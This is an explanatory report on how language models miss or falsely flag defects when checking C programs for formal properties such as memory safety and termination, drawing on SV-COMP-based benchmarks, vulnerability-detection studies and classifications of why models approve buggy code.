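# How language models miss real bugs when they analyse code, and why they sometimes explain away a bug they have found

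## What does a model do when it checks code, and what counts as a miss?

Large language models can read a program's source code and say whether it contains a defect. Programmers use them to review changes, look for security holes and check code against exact requirements. The models sometimes report defects that do not exist, and sometimes approve code that has one. A model that wrongly approves code may never have considered the input that triggers the defect, may have reasoned wrongly, may have misread the question, or may have described the defect correctly and then argued that it did not matter. To tell these failures apart, we need to know exactly what the model had to establish, and a very short C program is enough to show this.

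```c
extern unsigned int __VERIFIER_nondet_uint(void);
int main(void) {
    int a[10];
    unsigned int i = __VERIFIER_nondet_uint();
    if (i <= 10) {
        a[i] = 0;
    }
    return 0;
}
```

The array `a` has ten elements, numbered 0 to 9. The function with the long name stands for a nondeterministic input, which the analyst must assume can be any value of its type, here any of the 4,294,967,296 values of a 32-bit unsigned integer. The property, or exact requirement to check, is that no run of the program reads or writes outside an allocated object.

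This program violates the property. The input 10 passes the test `i <= 10`, and the program then writes to `a[10]`, just past the end of the array. That one run is enough to justify a "violated" verdict, because it shows an input the program can really receive and the step at which the run breaks the requirement. Nobody needs to check the other 4,294,967,295 inputs, which are all harmless.

With `<` in place of `<=`, the property holds, but the justification now has to cover every input. If `i` is 10 or more, the write never happens, and if `i` is 9 or less, the write lands inside the array. Those two cases cover all 4.3 billion runs. Testing 0, 5 and 9 would cover only three of them, and the faulty version passes the same three tests.

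### One bad run against all runs

Properties of this kind share a logical form:

- The property holds if, for every run of the program, the run is good.
- The property is violated if there is at least one run that is bad.

Each statement is the negation of the other. The annual software verification competition, SV-COMP, bases its rules on them. Its *Call for Participation* defines the answer TRUE to mean that no path violates the specification and FALSE to mean that some path does. A run here is one complete execution, with a particular value for each nondeterministic input and, if the program has several threads, a particular order in which they take their steps.

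The two verdicts therefore require different amounts of work, and the evidence for each shows this most clearly. A witness is checkable evidence for a verdict. For a violation, it can be as little as the number 10. For a property that holds, it is usually a set of invariants, which are statements that stay true whenever execution passes a given point. According to *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), a proposed exchange format for verification tasks, a witness should make checking a verdict inherently simpler than reaching it. The competition's time limits give a rough measure of the difference. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that a tool gets 15 minutes of processor time to reach a verdict. A second tool then gets 1.5 minutes to confirm a violation witness, or 5 minutes to confirm a correctness witness.

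A violation can be quick to confirm but still hard to find, since only one input in 4.3 billion exposes the bug above. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) also cites a limit in principle, Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial question about program behaviour correctly for every program. Verification tools deal with this limit by sometimes returning "unknown".

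A language model usually works without any of this machinery. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) gave models the C code, an English description of one property, and the sizes of integers and pointers on the assumed machine. They prompted the model to go through the code step by step, tracking variables and pointers, and to finish with "Final answer: OKAY" or "Final answer: ERROR". The model did not run the program or provide a witness, and it was not allowed to answer "unknown".

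Only the last line of a response counts, so a response that describes the bug perfectly but ends in "OKAY" is wrong. A model can also write "holds" as easily as the other verdict, even though "holds" takes more work to justify. Sultan and colleagues required models to support each answer that a program could run forever with a witness, a piece of evidence that a tool can check. The tool accepted the witness for only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct answers of that kind.

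### Five properties

Most of the evidence on missed defects in C programs concerns five properties, which SV-COMP defines as follows.

- Memory safety: every pointer the program follows leads to valid memory, every release of memory is valid, and the program never loses track of memory it has allocated.
- Absence of overflow: no operation on signed integers produces a value outside the range of its type.
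- Termination: every run reaches the end of the program.
- Reachability: no run calls a designated error function.
- Absence of data races: if several threads access the same memory location concurrently and at least one of them writes, all the accesses are atomic, meaning that no other thread can interrupt them.

The definitions are narrower than what programmers usually mean by a bug. The overflow property, for example, covers only signed integers, not unsigned ones, which in C wrap around to zero when they grow too large. The analyst must also assume that `malloc`, the standard function for requesting memory, never fails. A model that rejects a program for not checking whether `malloc` failed has therefore raised a false alarm, even though many reviewers would welcome the advice.

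Unlike violations of the other four properties, a termination violation is an infinite run, so no test can show it in full. SV-COMP instead accepts a path to a point in the program that the run then visits infinitely often. If the run repeats itself, the evidence also includes a second path from that point back to itself. In one example from Sultan and colleagues, a variable starts between -5 and 5 and eventually reaches 0, after which the loop never ends.

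### How SV-COMP establishes its verdicts

The 2026 competition ran 61 tools on 36,402 tasks in C. Each task consists of a program, a property and an expected verdict. Research and development groups contribute the tasks. Organisers and participants then remove unsuitable programs and repair technical faults in others, as SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* describes. During a training phase, the organisers run every participating tool and circulate the results. Teams can report problems with a task during this phase and challenge its validity again after the final runs. If a task changes after the deadline, the organisers leave it out of the scores.

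Each SV-COMP task comes with an expected verdict. The verdict stands because dozens of tools have analysed the task and their developers, who lose points whenever an expected verdict is wrong, have had the chance to object. This is strong evidence, but it does not amount to a proof for every task, so Bayer and colleagues, who built their benchmark from the 2025 edition, simplify a little when they describe its verdicts as established by formal verification tools. The task collection's *merge requests* page on GitLab includes a request to fix a verdict and another, merged in December 2023, to remove undefined behaviour (operations to which the C standard assigns no meaning) from a family of tasks. SV-COMP acknowledges that C is underspecified, and its community has to agree on what each task is intended to mean.

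Since 2015, SV-COMP has required tools to give a machine-checkable witness for every violation they report. Until 2017, they could report that a property held without giving a witness. Some kinds of task still have no workable format for correctness witnesses. For those tasks, a "holds" answer counts as correct if it matches the expected verdict.

### Misses, false alarms and the always-"holds" checker

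A miss, or false negative, is a verdict of "holds" when the program violates the property. A false alarm, or false positive, is a verdict of "violated" when the property holds. Recall is the share of violating programs that a checker catches, so a recall of 75% means it misses a quarter of them. Precision is the share of its "violated" verdicts that are correct.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides misses when violations are rare. Bayer and colleagues report that the property holds in about 80% of tasks in the SV-COMP data. The table compares two hypothetical checkers on 1,000 tasks in that proportion. One always answers "holds", and the other catches 150 of the 200 violations but raises a false alarm on 160 of the 800 programs without one.

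| | Always answers "holds" | Catches three violations in four |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 790 of 1,000 (79%) |
| Recall | 0 of 200 (0%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Precision | undefined: no "violated" verdicts | 150 of 310 (48%) |
| Average of the accuracies on holding and violating programs | 50% | 77.5% |

The useless checker has the higher accuracy. Bayer and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on 500 tasks, half violating and half holding. They report accuracy for each half as well as the average, which matters because most models do much better on the holding half.

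A checker's precision on a balanced benchmark will be higher than what a programmer sees in code that is mostly sound. The second checker in the table, for example, would reach a precision of 79% on an evenly divided set, because there would be fewer sound programs on which to raise false alarms. It would still catch the same share of the bugs, since recall does not depend on the mix of buggy and sound programs.

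### Why a miss costs 32 points

SV-COMP deals with the problem through its scoring. The table gives the version that Sultan and colleagues applied to termination.

| Answer | Every run terminates | Some run never ends |
|---|---|---|
| "Terminates" | +2 | -32 (miss) |
| "Does not terminate" | -16 (false alarm) | +1 with a valid witness, 0 without |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |

Of the 2,328 programs in the test set, 65.6% terminate, so a checker that always answers "terminates" is right about two-thirds of the time. But it scores -22,578 points, where the maximum is 3,855.

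SV-COMP's organisers award more points for a correct proof than for a correct bug report because proving correctness should be harder than finding errors, and they set large penalties so that one right answer cannot make up for a wrong one. Sultan and colleagues instead stress safety in explaining the asymmetry, because software with an infinite loop may go into service after a miss.

Although a miss carries the heavier penalty, a checker that may answer "unknown" needs the same confidence for either verdict, because each penalty is sixteen times the matching reward. If the checker believes with probability *p* that a program terminates, answering "terminates" beats answering "unknown" only if 2*p* exceeds 32(1 − *p*), which requires *p* above 32/34, or about 94%. The required confidence for "does not terminate", assuming a valid witness, is 16/17, which is the same figure. The heavier penalty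 for a miss favours "does not terminate" only when the checker has to choose one of the two verdicts, in which case "terminates" is the better choice only if *p* is above roughly 65%.

### The same words with the opposite meaning

The meaning of "false negative" depends on what counts as positive. In this report, as in the work of Sultan and colleagues, the positive case is a defect, so a false negative is a missed bug. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) takes correct code as the positive case, so its false negatives are rejections of correct code and its false positives are acceptances of buggy code. It reports a false negative rate of 26.2% for GPT-4o with the simplest prompt on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Reading that figure as a miss rate would overstate the miss rate about tenfold, because GPT-4o accepted 2.44% of the buggy programs in that test.

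### What counts as a defect

The more exactly a task defines a defect, the more firmly we can say that a model has missed one. In formal checking, the write to `a[10]` is a violation regardless of what lies after the array in memory, because the property concerns only the bounds of objects. Defining defects this precisely takes some effort. Bayer and colleagues first tried about 1,000 test programs from the verification tool CBMC, with a prompt that only listed types of error such as "pointer safety" and "memory leaks". For some programs, the right answer depended on the compiler version, on how one reads the C standard, or on settings that the model wasn't given. Only 179 tasks remained after filtering.

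Vulnerability detection looks for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Its benchmarks often label code with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of flaw. The write to `a[10]` would come under CWE-121, overflow of a buffer on the stack. Whether it is a vulnerability in a real product depends on who supplies `i` and what the stray write can damage, and a few lines of code seldom show either. The two fields overlap. SV-COMP, for example, includes test programs labelled with CWE numbers, including CWE-121, and pairs them with the memory-safety property, so that a loose label becomes a question with a definite answer.

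Code review has the loosest standard. The reviewer compares the code with a request in ordinary language and may also object to the code's speed or style. Jin and Chen tested a narrow form of the task, in which models judged whole Python functions against a written description. Even so, in 14.1% of the 4,190 cases where a model rejected correct code and explained why, its main reason was a requirement that nobody had stated. A reviewer who believes that no caller will pass 10 may approve the write to `a[10]`, and it is hard to prove that reviewer wrong without a stated property.

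## How often do models miss real defects?

Miss rates are easiest to measure when the property being checked is precisely defined and the right verdict is known. On the 500 C tasks that Bayer and colleagues took from SV-COMP, 14 language models approved almost a third of the defective programs and rejected very few of the correct ones. Other studies, including some on newer models, found many false alarms and fewer misses. The studies used different tasks, prompt wording and programs, and showed the models different amounts of code. Any of these differences can change which error is more common.

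### The 500-task benchmark

The benchmark has 100 tasks for each of the five SV-COMP properties, 50 with programs that violate the property. The programs range from 8 to 398 lines, with a median of 56. Bayer and colleagues balanced violating and non-violating programs within each band of length, so that guessing from length alone would not help a model. They used only single-file programs that need no custom headers, and they removed all comments because a comment might reveal the verdict.

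Each model attempted the tasks four times, with thinking mode off and, where possible, the randomness in its output set to zero. DeepSeek R1 is a partial exception on thinking mode, because it reasons at length by design. Responses that ran out of space or time, or had no readable verdict, counted as wrong. The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over the four runs.

| Model | Property holds | Property violated | Violated, programs of 101–400 lines |
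|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.3 | 92.0 | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.9 | 90.8 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 95.8 | 87.8 | 75.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.7 | 86.1 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.7 | 85.2 | 71.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.9 | 84.2 | 67.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 84.8 | 84.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 93.7 | 74.8 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.4 | 56.9 | 34.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 675B | 97.8 | 50.2 | 12.5 |
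| Qwen3-8B | 90.7 | 49.4 | 34.9 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 97.2 | 42.1 | 13.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 93.8 | 41.7 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 97.5 | 38.7 | 16.1 |

Every model did better on sound programs, where the property holds, than on programs that violate it. The gap is about one point for the two GPT-OSS models and almost 59 points for Qwen3-Coder-30B. A model's score on sound programs is a poor predictor of how many bugs it will catch. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large 3 scored almost the same on sound programs, but Opus 4.7 failed on 8% of the violations and Mistral Large 3 on half of them.

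Bayer and colleagues also examined one of the four runs answer by answer and counted 1,069 misses and 148 false alarms. In that run, 14 models made about 3,500 judgements on 250 violating programs, so the pooled miss rate was about 31%. The same calculation for the sound programs gives a false-alarm rate of about 4%. The misses range from inputs that the model never considered to bugs that it found and then dismissed.

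Few models are close to that 31%. In the four-run averages, the six models at the bottom of the table gave almost three-quarters of the wrong answers on violating programs. The other eight were wrong on about 14% of the violating programs.

The bias towards answering "holds" also varies with the property. Opus 4.7 caught every overflow violation but was wrong on 6.5% of the programs free of overflow. On memory safety, it made no mistakes on safe programs but missed 14.5% of violations. GPT-OSS 120B caught every program that can run forever but was wrong on 23.5% of those that always terminate. Each figure is based on only 50 tasks, so small differences between properties mean little, but the gap for GPT-OSS 120B is too wide to attribute to chance.

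### Longer programs

Violations become harder to catch as programs grow. Qwen3-32B caught 90.0% of them in programs of up to 25 lines and 32.1% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Opus 4.7 fell to 77.7% in the longer programs. Most models stayed about as accurate on sound programs. Mistral Large 3 was right on 98.5% of the sound programs over 100 lines but caught only 12.5% of the violations, so at that length it behaved much like a checker that always answers "holds".

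A plausible explanation is that models answer "holds" when they find nothing wrong. A violation may depend on a single path, which is easier to overlook in a longer program because there are more paths to check. Models would then miss more violations in longer programs, but their results on sound programs would not change.

The apparent effect of length may also reflect other differences between short and long programs. Qwen3-32B detected 39.0% of memory-safety violations in programs of all lengths but only 5.0% in programs of more than 100 lines, yet its detection rate for non-termination was slightly higher in the longer programs, at 92.5% compared with 88.5% overall. The percentages imply that only about ten programs of more than 100 lines violated each property, so the figures for individual properties are rough.

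Bayer and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on real-world difficulty, because real software is much longer than 400 lines and spans many files. They are probably right about the effect of length, but SV-COMP's contributors choose programs that will challenge verification tools, and these may be harder than ordinary code of the same length.

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, could find 265 known vulnerabilities in real C, C++ and Java projects. Such agents can search a whole repository and run commands in it. Here too, the vulnerabilities they missed tended to involve larger files. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, neither agent noticed the project's own function for allocating messages, so both missed that the code failed to release a message.

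### Studies with more false alarms than misses

The closest contrary evidence comes from the same competition. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) tested four models on SV-COMP 2026 tasks about memory errors, leaks and overflow. In its method, the model first summarises in English what each function does and what it requires of its callers, starting with the functions that call no others. It then checks each function against the summaries of the functions it calls.

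Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 4 of the 1,266 violations and raised false alarms on 354 of the 1,520 sound tasks. GPT-5.4's errors were more evenly split, with 165 misses and 230 false alarms. (One sentence in the paper defines a "positive" as a task where the property holds, but its scoring and discussion make sense only if a positive is a violation.) When Sonnet 4.6 received each whole program in a single prompt, it missed 18 violations and raised 267 false alarms on a slightly smaller set, so the summaries do not explain why most of its errors were false alarms.

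Vulnerability researchers often test models on pairs of functions, one with a known flaw and the other its repaired version. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on 1,468 functions from such pairs. All six models missed 37 of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 103 of the safe ones.

These numbers count only the unanimous errors, and Hu and colleagues found comparable false-alarm and miss rates for most types of flaw. The difference between 103 and 37 therefore suggests mainly that the models share more of their false alarms than of their misses. Hu and colleagues attribute this to surface patterns, with all the models flagging safe code because it looks like typical vulnerable code.

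A smaller test used 64 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. The flaws were use-after-free errors, in which a program goes on using memory that it has already released. Sonnet 5 flagged 46% of the repaired functions and GPT-5.6-sol flagged 38%. Both had an overall accuracy of 59%, where guessing would give 50%. Since half the functions were vulnerable, these figures imply that Sonnet 5 missed about 36% of the flaws and GPT-5.6-sol about 44%. Sonnet 5 therefore made more errors by false alarm than by missing flaws, and GPT-5.6-sol showed the reverse pattern.

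*SBVUL* (2026) presents a detection method in which the model points to individual vulnerable statements instead of only judging the function as a whole. With this method, Claude Opus 5.5, a successor to Opus 4.7, flagged 94% of 200 vulnerable functions and missed about 6%, but it also flagged 54% of the repaired versions. In 54 of the 200 vulnerable functions (27%), it identified none of the statements that make up the vulnerability. It still flagged 41 of those 54 because of other statements, and a test that checks only whether the model flagged the function would count those 41 as successes.

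A model can also get a misleadingly high score by flagging code too readily. Many studies report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On a set that pairs vulnerable code with its repaired version, a checker that flags everything has 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 0.67. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) reports F1 for seven models on PrimeVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities and their repairs. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 0.66, so none of the seven beat a checker that flags everything. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.60.

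### The question and the prompt

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to accept a faulty program than to reject a correct one in one of these studies, but less likely to in another. On the 500 C tasks, it was wrong on 15.8% of the violating programs and 5.1% of the sound ones. Jin and Chen asked it whether Python functions met a written description. On MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, it approved 6.6% of the buggy functions and rejected 58.5% of the correct ones.

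The two studies cover different languages and bugs, but much of the contrast probably comes from what they count as a defect. A model can more easily add its own requirements to a description in ordinary language than to an exact property. The prompt that Bayer and colleagues used narrows the question further by telling the model to answer "OKAY" as long as the stated property holds, even if the code has other problems. This instruction should prevent many false alarms, but it might also encourage a model to approve a genuine violation. Only a comparison with and without the instruction could show whether it does.

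Jin and Chen varied the prompt while keeping the code the same. GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct MBPP functions when asked for only a yes or no, 74.1% when also asked for an explanation, and 87.9% when asked for an explanation and a repair. Between the shortest and longest prompts, the number of false alarms rose from 184 to 451, while the number of misses fell from 19 to almost none. The longer prompt made GPT-4o stricter without making it better at telling correct code from buggy code.

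The effect was not universal. On HumanEval, the other large set of exercises in the study, asking Mistral Small 3.1 for an explanation lowered its false-alarm rate from 35.9% to 31.1% but raised its miss rate from 6.7% to 14.6%. Most of the models in the study are now old. Sonnet 4.5, the newest, changed much less than GPT-4o. Its false-alarm rate on MBPP rose from 58.5% with the shortest prompt to 62.3% with the longest.

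Dividing the work into steps can also shift the balance between missed defects and false alarms. In the tests by Li and Song, Qwen3.5-27B missed 218 violations and raised 106 false alarms when it received whole programs. With function summaries, it missed 97 and raised 277 false alarms. Sonnet 4.6, a larger model, had more false alarms than missed violations under both methods.

### Missing context

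A function that opens a file and never closes it may be safe if another function closes the file later, so nobody can tell from the first function alone whether it has a bug. In the study by Hu and colleagues, models that saw only part of a project flagged 75% of the functions that failed to release a resource and 73% of the safe ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Hu and colleagues conclude that models tend to assume a leak when the code they can see doesn't release the resource.

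In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Code missed a real memory leak and reported a false one in similar code. In the image-processing software ImageMagick, a function allocates a buffer and can return early without releasing it. Claude Code judged this safe because of a release 46 lines further down, which the early return skips. In a memory-management function from the Linux kernel, it saw another early return without a release and reported a leak, but the calling function cleans up after the failure.

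Codex found 60% of the 110 known C and C++ vulnerabilities in that study, and Claude Code found 59%. Of the 155 Java vulnerabilities, Codex found 64% and Claude Code found 82%. Li and colleagues traced 40 of Codex's 44 misses in C and C++, and 40 of Claude Code's 45, to two related causes. Either the agent did not recognise what one of the project's functions does, such as allocating or releasing memory, or it understood the function but never examined the relevant place where the code calls it.

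When they then gave the agents a list of each project's allocation and release functions, Codex's recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90%, and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. The agents had therefore missed many of the leaks because they lacked information about the project.

Li and colleagues also ran the agents on current versions of 24 open-source projects and modules. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities these contain, so the researchers could check whether the warnings were correct but not count the vulnerabilities the agents missed. Of Claude Code's 131 warnings, 103 were false, compared with 9 of Codex's 44. Claude Code most often raised a false alarm because it mistook a harmless operation for a dangerous one, which happened in 43 cases. In another 20 it failed to follow the code into other functions, as in the Linux example, and in 19 it overlooked something that made the code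 safe, such as a check or a release.

Claude Code also found more of the 265 known vulnerabilities, 192 against 165 for Codex. It seems to have a lower threshold for reporting a problem, which would raise both numbers. Li and colleagues note that Codex used about 32 tool calls for each warning and Claude Code about 21, which suggests that Codex checked its suspicions more thoroughly before reporting them. The comparison calls for caution because the researchers used Codex to sort the true warnings from the false ones, including its own. They checked 621 of these labels by hand and found 94% correct.

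### The choice of test programs

The ratio of misses to false alarms depends on the share of programs that are defective, even if the model, property and prompt stay the same. The 1,069 misses and 148 false alarms come from a benchmark in which half the programs violate the property. In the full SV-COMP collection, about 20% do. At the same error rates, 1,000 programs with that share of violations would produce about 61 misses and 34 false alarms, so the ratio would fall from about seven to one to less than two to one. If fewer than about 12% of the programs were defective, false alarms would outnumber misses.

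Miss rates also depend on the kind of defect. Of the 1,266 violating tasks that Li and Song used, 921 come from the Juliet test suite, whose synthetic programs usually make the flaw easy to see. Sonnet 4.6 missed none of those. All four of its misses involved data structures such as linked lists and arrays. It also raised false alarms on 251 of the 569 sound tasks of that kind. It would probably have higher miss and false-alarm rates on a benchmark with fewer Juliet programs.

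Pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions are a hard test for false alarms. A repair may change only a line or two, so a model that reacts to the general look of the code will flag both versions. Sonnet 5 flagged both in 42% of the 64 use-after-free pairs. A sound function in everyday code doesn't have to resemble a vulnerable one so closely, so the false-alarm rate on pairs may overstate the rate a programmer would see.

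When defects are rare, even a much lower false-alarm rate can burden developers. *SBVUL* estimates this burden for Opus 5.5, assuming that 3% of functions are vulnerable. At the error rates it measured, a developer would have to check about 25 flagged functions to find one that the model had flagged for the right reason. With a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, a tenth of the measured figure, the developer would still have to check three or four.

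## In what ways do models miss defects?

Finding out why a model gave a wrong "holds" verdict requires reading the reasoning above the verdict. Bayer and colleagues examined the reasoning behind all 1,069 misses in one run of their benchmark, using Claude Opus 4.7 for most of the reading, and sorted the misses into five kinds. In 44% of the misses, the model being tested never considered the input or path that triggers the defect. In another 27%, it described the defect and then argued that the defect did not matter.

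The faulty program with the ten-element array, which writes to `a[10]` when its input is 10, can illustrate all five kinds. A model might wrongly approve it in any of these ways:

- Missed edge case: the model tries inputs such as 0 and 5, finds them harmless and never considers 10.
- Identified but dismissed: it notices that the input 10 causes a write past the end of the array, then argues that the write does no damage.
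- Incorrect reasoning: it considers 10 but gets a step wrong, for example by counting eleven elements in the array.
- Quantifier confusion: it observes that the input can be small enough for the write to be safe, and takes this as proof that the program is safe.
- Superficial analysis: it mentions the `if` test and answers "holds" without working anything through.

The table gives the number of misses of each kind, with its share of all the misses for that property.

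| Property | Missed edge case | Identified but dismissed | Incorrect reasoning | Quantifier confusion | Superficial | All misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 186 (68%) | 77 (28%) | 8 (3%) | 1 (<1%) | 1 (<1%) | 273 |
| Overflow | 85 (40%) | 68 (32%) | 57 (27%) | 4 (2%) | 0 | 214 |
| Termination | 9 (7%) | 25 (18%) | 36 (26%) | 66 (49%) | 0 | 136 |
| Reachability | 88 (37%) | 50 (21%) | 79 (33%) | 13 (5%) | 11 (5%) | 241 |
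| Data races | 106 (52%) | 72 (35%) | 27 (13%) | 0 | 0 | 205 |
| All five | 474 (44%) | 292 (27%) | 207 (19%) | 84 (8%) | 12 (1%) | 1,069 |

### Differences between the properties

On memory safety, more than two-thirds of the misses came from overlooking edge cases. Bayer and colleagues report that the models typically traced a normal run of the program and did not try inputs chosen to cause errors. Overlooked edge cases were also the largest group of misses for data races. A race may appear only when two threads take their steps in one particular order, and that order is easy to overlook.

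The misses on termination follow quite a different pattern. Only 9 of the 136 were missed edge cases, while 66 came from quantifier confusion, typically the belief that a program always ends because it can end. Those 66 are almost four-fifths of all the quantifier confusion in the run. The false alarms on termination suggest a similar problem. Opus 4.7 also sorted the run's 148 false alarms, using different categories, and attributed 23 of the 31 on termination to a misunderstanding of the property. Models therefore often seem to answer a different question about termination from the one in the prompt.

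Incorrect reasoning accounted for a third of the reachability misses and about a quarter of those on overflow and termination. The category includes arithmetic errors on overflow and, on reachability, mistakes about where execution goes next. For example, Ministral 3 8B overlooked that a function carries on after a recursive call returns. When the researchers read wrong answers on the CBMC programs they had tried first, they found basic arithmetic errors, array positions off by one, and gaps in the models' knowledge of C's standard library and memory layout. The five-way scheme groups arithmetic errors with gaps in library knowledge, although the two problems need different fixes.

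Dismissed findings are spread more evenly, from 18% of the misses on termination to 35% on data races. Bayer and colleagues call dismissal especially prevalent for memory safety and data races, although it accounted for a larger share of the misses on overflow than on memory safety. Memory safety ranks first when dismissals are measured as a share of all judgements on violating programs, because models missed more of its violations overall. For each property, 14 models judged 50 violating programs, giving about 700 judgements. Dismissals made up 11% of those judgements on memory safety, 10% on data races, 10% on overflow, 7% on reachability and 4% on termination.

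Chance could explain the differences among memory safety, data races and overflow on either measure. It is less likely to explain the gap between data races and termination. But all 14 models judged the same 50 programs for each property, so one difficult program can add up to 14 misses to a row of the table. For example, seven models missed the same termination program.

### How far to trust the labels

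Bayer and colleagues considered it infeasible to read every wrong answer, so they reviewed some by hand and had Opus 4.7 assign each miss to one of the preset categories. They do not report how often its labels agreed with a person's, and they do not publish its instructions or formal definitions of the categories. The share of misses in each category is therefore based on one model's labels, with an unknown error rate.

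Opus 4.7, the judge, was also one of the 14 models tested. It missed only about 20 of the 250 violating programs, so any leniency towards its own answers would hardly affect the totals. Its failure to recognise some defects could matter more. The judge has to identify the defect to tell a missed edge case from a dismissed finding, and Opus 4.7 had wrongly approved those 20 programs itself. If all the other models missed the same 20, those programs would account for 280 of the 1,069 misses. Being told that the programs were defective would have helped the judge, but it is unclear what the researchers told it about each defect.

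Some answers fit two categories. In one termination program, Mistral Large 3 found that an unsigned number, counting down in twos, would wrap around instead of going below zero, but wrongly concluded that the countdown would still reach zero. This could count as a dismissed finding, because the model found the mechanism of the bug and explained it away, or as incorrect reasoning, because the explanation rests on a false claim about odd numbers. If a quarter of the answers labelled as dismissals were counted as incorrect reasoning instead, the share of dismissals would fall from 27% to about 20%, and incorrect reasoning would rise from 19% to 26%.

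Missed edge cases and quantifier confusion are also hard to separate. A model that follows one normal run, finds nothing wrong and answers "holds" has missed the edge case, but it has also treated one good run as evidence that every run is good. Outside termination, Opus 4.7 used the quantifier label only 18 times. It may have reserved that label for answers that show the confusion explicitly, such as arguing that a loop will end because it can end.

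The preset categories shape the result. The judge could choose "misunderstood specification" for false alarms but not for misses. Devstral 2 approved a program that writes 41 bytes into a 40-byte structure, on the grounds that the extra byte was still on the stack. Bayer and colleagues present this as a dismissed finding and say the model reasoned about practical behaviour instead of applying the formal property. Under the headings for false alarms, the same mistake might well have counted as a misunderstood specification.

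Another judge might have divided the misses quite differently. Hu and colleagues asked three language models to list, in their own words, the flaws in 3,000 structured analyses of C and C++ functions. GPT-4.1 reported 152 cases in which the verdict contradicted the analysis, which resembles dismissing a bug after finding it. Another model reported 2,205. It listed about twice as many flaws overall, but contradictions also made up a larger share of its list, 10.5% against 1.5% for GPT-4.1. A judge choosing from five fixed categories should be more consistent than one listing flaws freely, but we can't know how much more without comparing them.

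Checking the labels against human judgement would take fairly little work. Two people labelling 200 randomly chosen misses could estimate the share of dismissals to within about six percentage points. How often they agreed would also show whether the categories are clear enough to use.

### Which models the shares describe

The six weakest models gave almost three-quarters of the wrong answers on violating programs, so the totals mostly describe them. The other eight models had only about 280 misses between them. Opus 4.7 labelled 292 misses as dismissals, so the totals would fit whether none or most of those 280 were dismissals. Bayer and colleagues do not break the five kinds of miss down by model, so 27% is not an estimate for a strong model. The share of dismissals could rise or fall as models improve. A better model overlooks fewer inputs, which would raise the share, but it may also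 apply the property more strictly once it has found something, which would lower it.

The three Mistral models (Mistral Large 3, Devstral 2 and Ministral 3 8B) produced about half of all the termination misses, so much of the quantifier confusion could be specific to that family of models.

The models also ran with thinking mode off, though their step-by-step answers still gave the judge some reasoning to read. With thinking mode on, a model might find more of the triggering inputs, which would shrink the largest category. It would also have more opportunity to explain away a bug it had found. Bayer and colleagues tested two Qwen models with thinking mode on, but their classification does not cover those runs.

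### Two other ways to sort the errors

Two studies of security vulnerabilities classify reasoning errors in other ways. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 114 known vulnerabilities from real projects and on the repaired versions of the same code. Each model received two prompts for each version, for a total of 4,560 outputs. GPT-5 then compared the cause each model gave for a vulnerability with a verified account of the real one.

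The researchers derived their list of 12 failure modes from reading 400 of the outputs. Errors in understanding the code and errors in logic were the most common. Two people independently coded 360 of the outputs and reached a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The final human judgement agreed with GPT-5 on 98.5% of the explanations GPT-5 had accepted and 91% of those it had rejected. That check covers only whether an explanation names the right cause, not which of the 12 modes applies, but the five-way classification has even less validation.

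Hu and colleagues instead based their eight modes on a structured record that they had models fill in. The record lists the pointers involved, the operations on them, the paths through the code and the verdict, and each mode describes a way that part of it can be wrong. To test whether the list of modes was complete, the researchers matched it against the 41,365 flaws that their three judges had reported, and all but 21 fitted one of the modes. Modes as broad as "scope error" can cover many different flaws, so this coverage is less impressive than it sounds.

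The next table matches the schemes by their definitions. The matches are approximate, since the three groups built their schemes for different purposes.

| Kind of miss in C programs | Nearest of the 12 modes | Nearest of the eight modes |
|---|---|---|
| Missed edge case | Wrong focus; incomplete evidence | Scope error; incomplete trace |
| Identified but dismissed | Partial matches only: flawed premise; contradiction | Partial matches only: external assumption; verdict inconsistency |
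| Incorrect reasoning | Misread data flow; misread control flow; error within a function; error across functions | Wrong state transition; alias error; fabricated path; reliance on dead code |
| Quantifier confusion | None | None |
| Superficial | Redundancy (a loose match) | None |
| No counterpart | Spurious cause; hallucination; over-inference | None |

A model makes an alias error when it fails to track that two pointers refer to the same memory. Dead code is code that can never run. Spurious causes, hallucination and over-inference mostly describe how a model comes to report a defect that isn't there, or to blame the wrong line for a real one. They are closer to the headings Bayer and colleagues used for false alarms, such as "fabricated bug" and "overly conservative".

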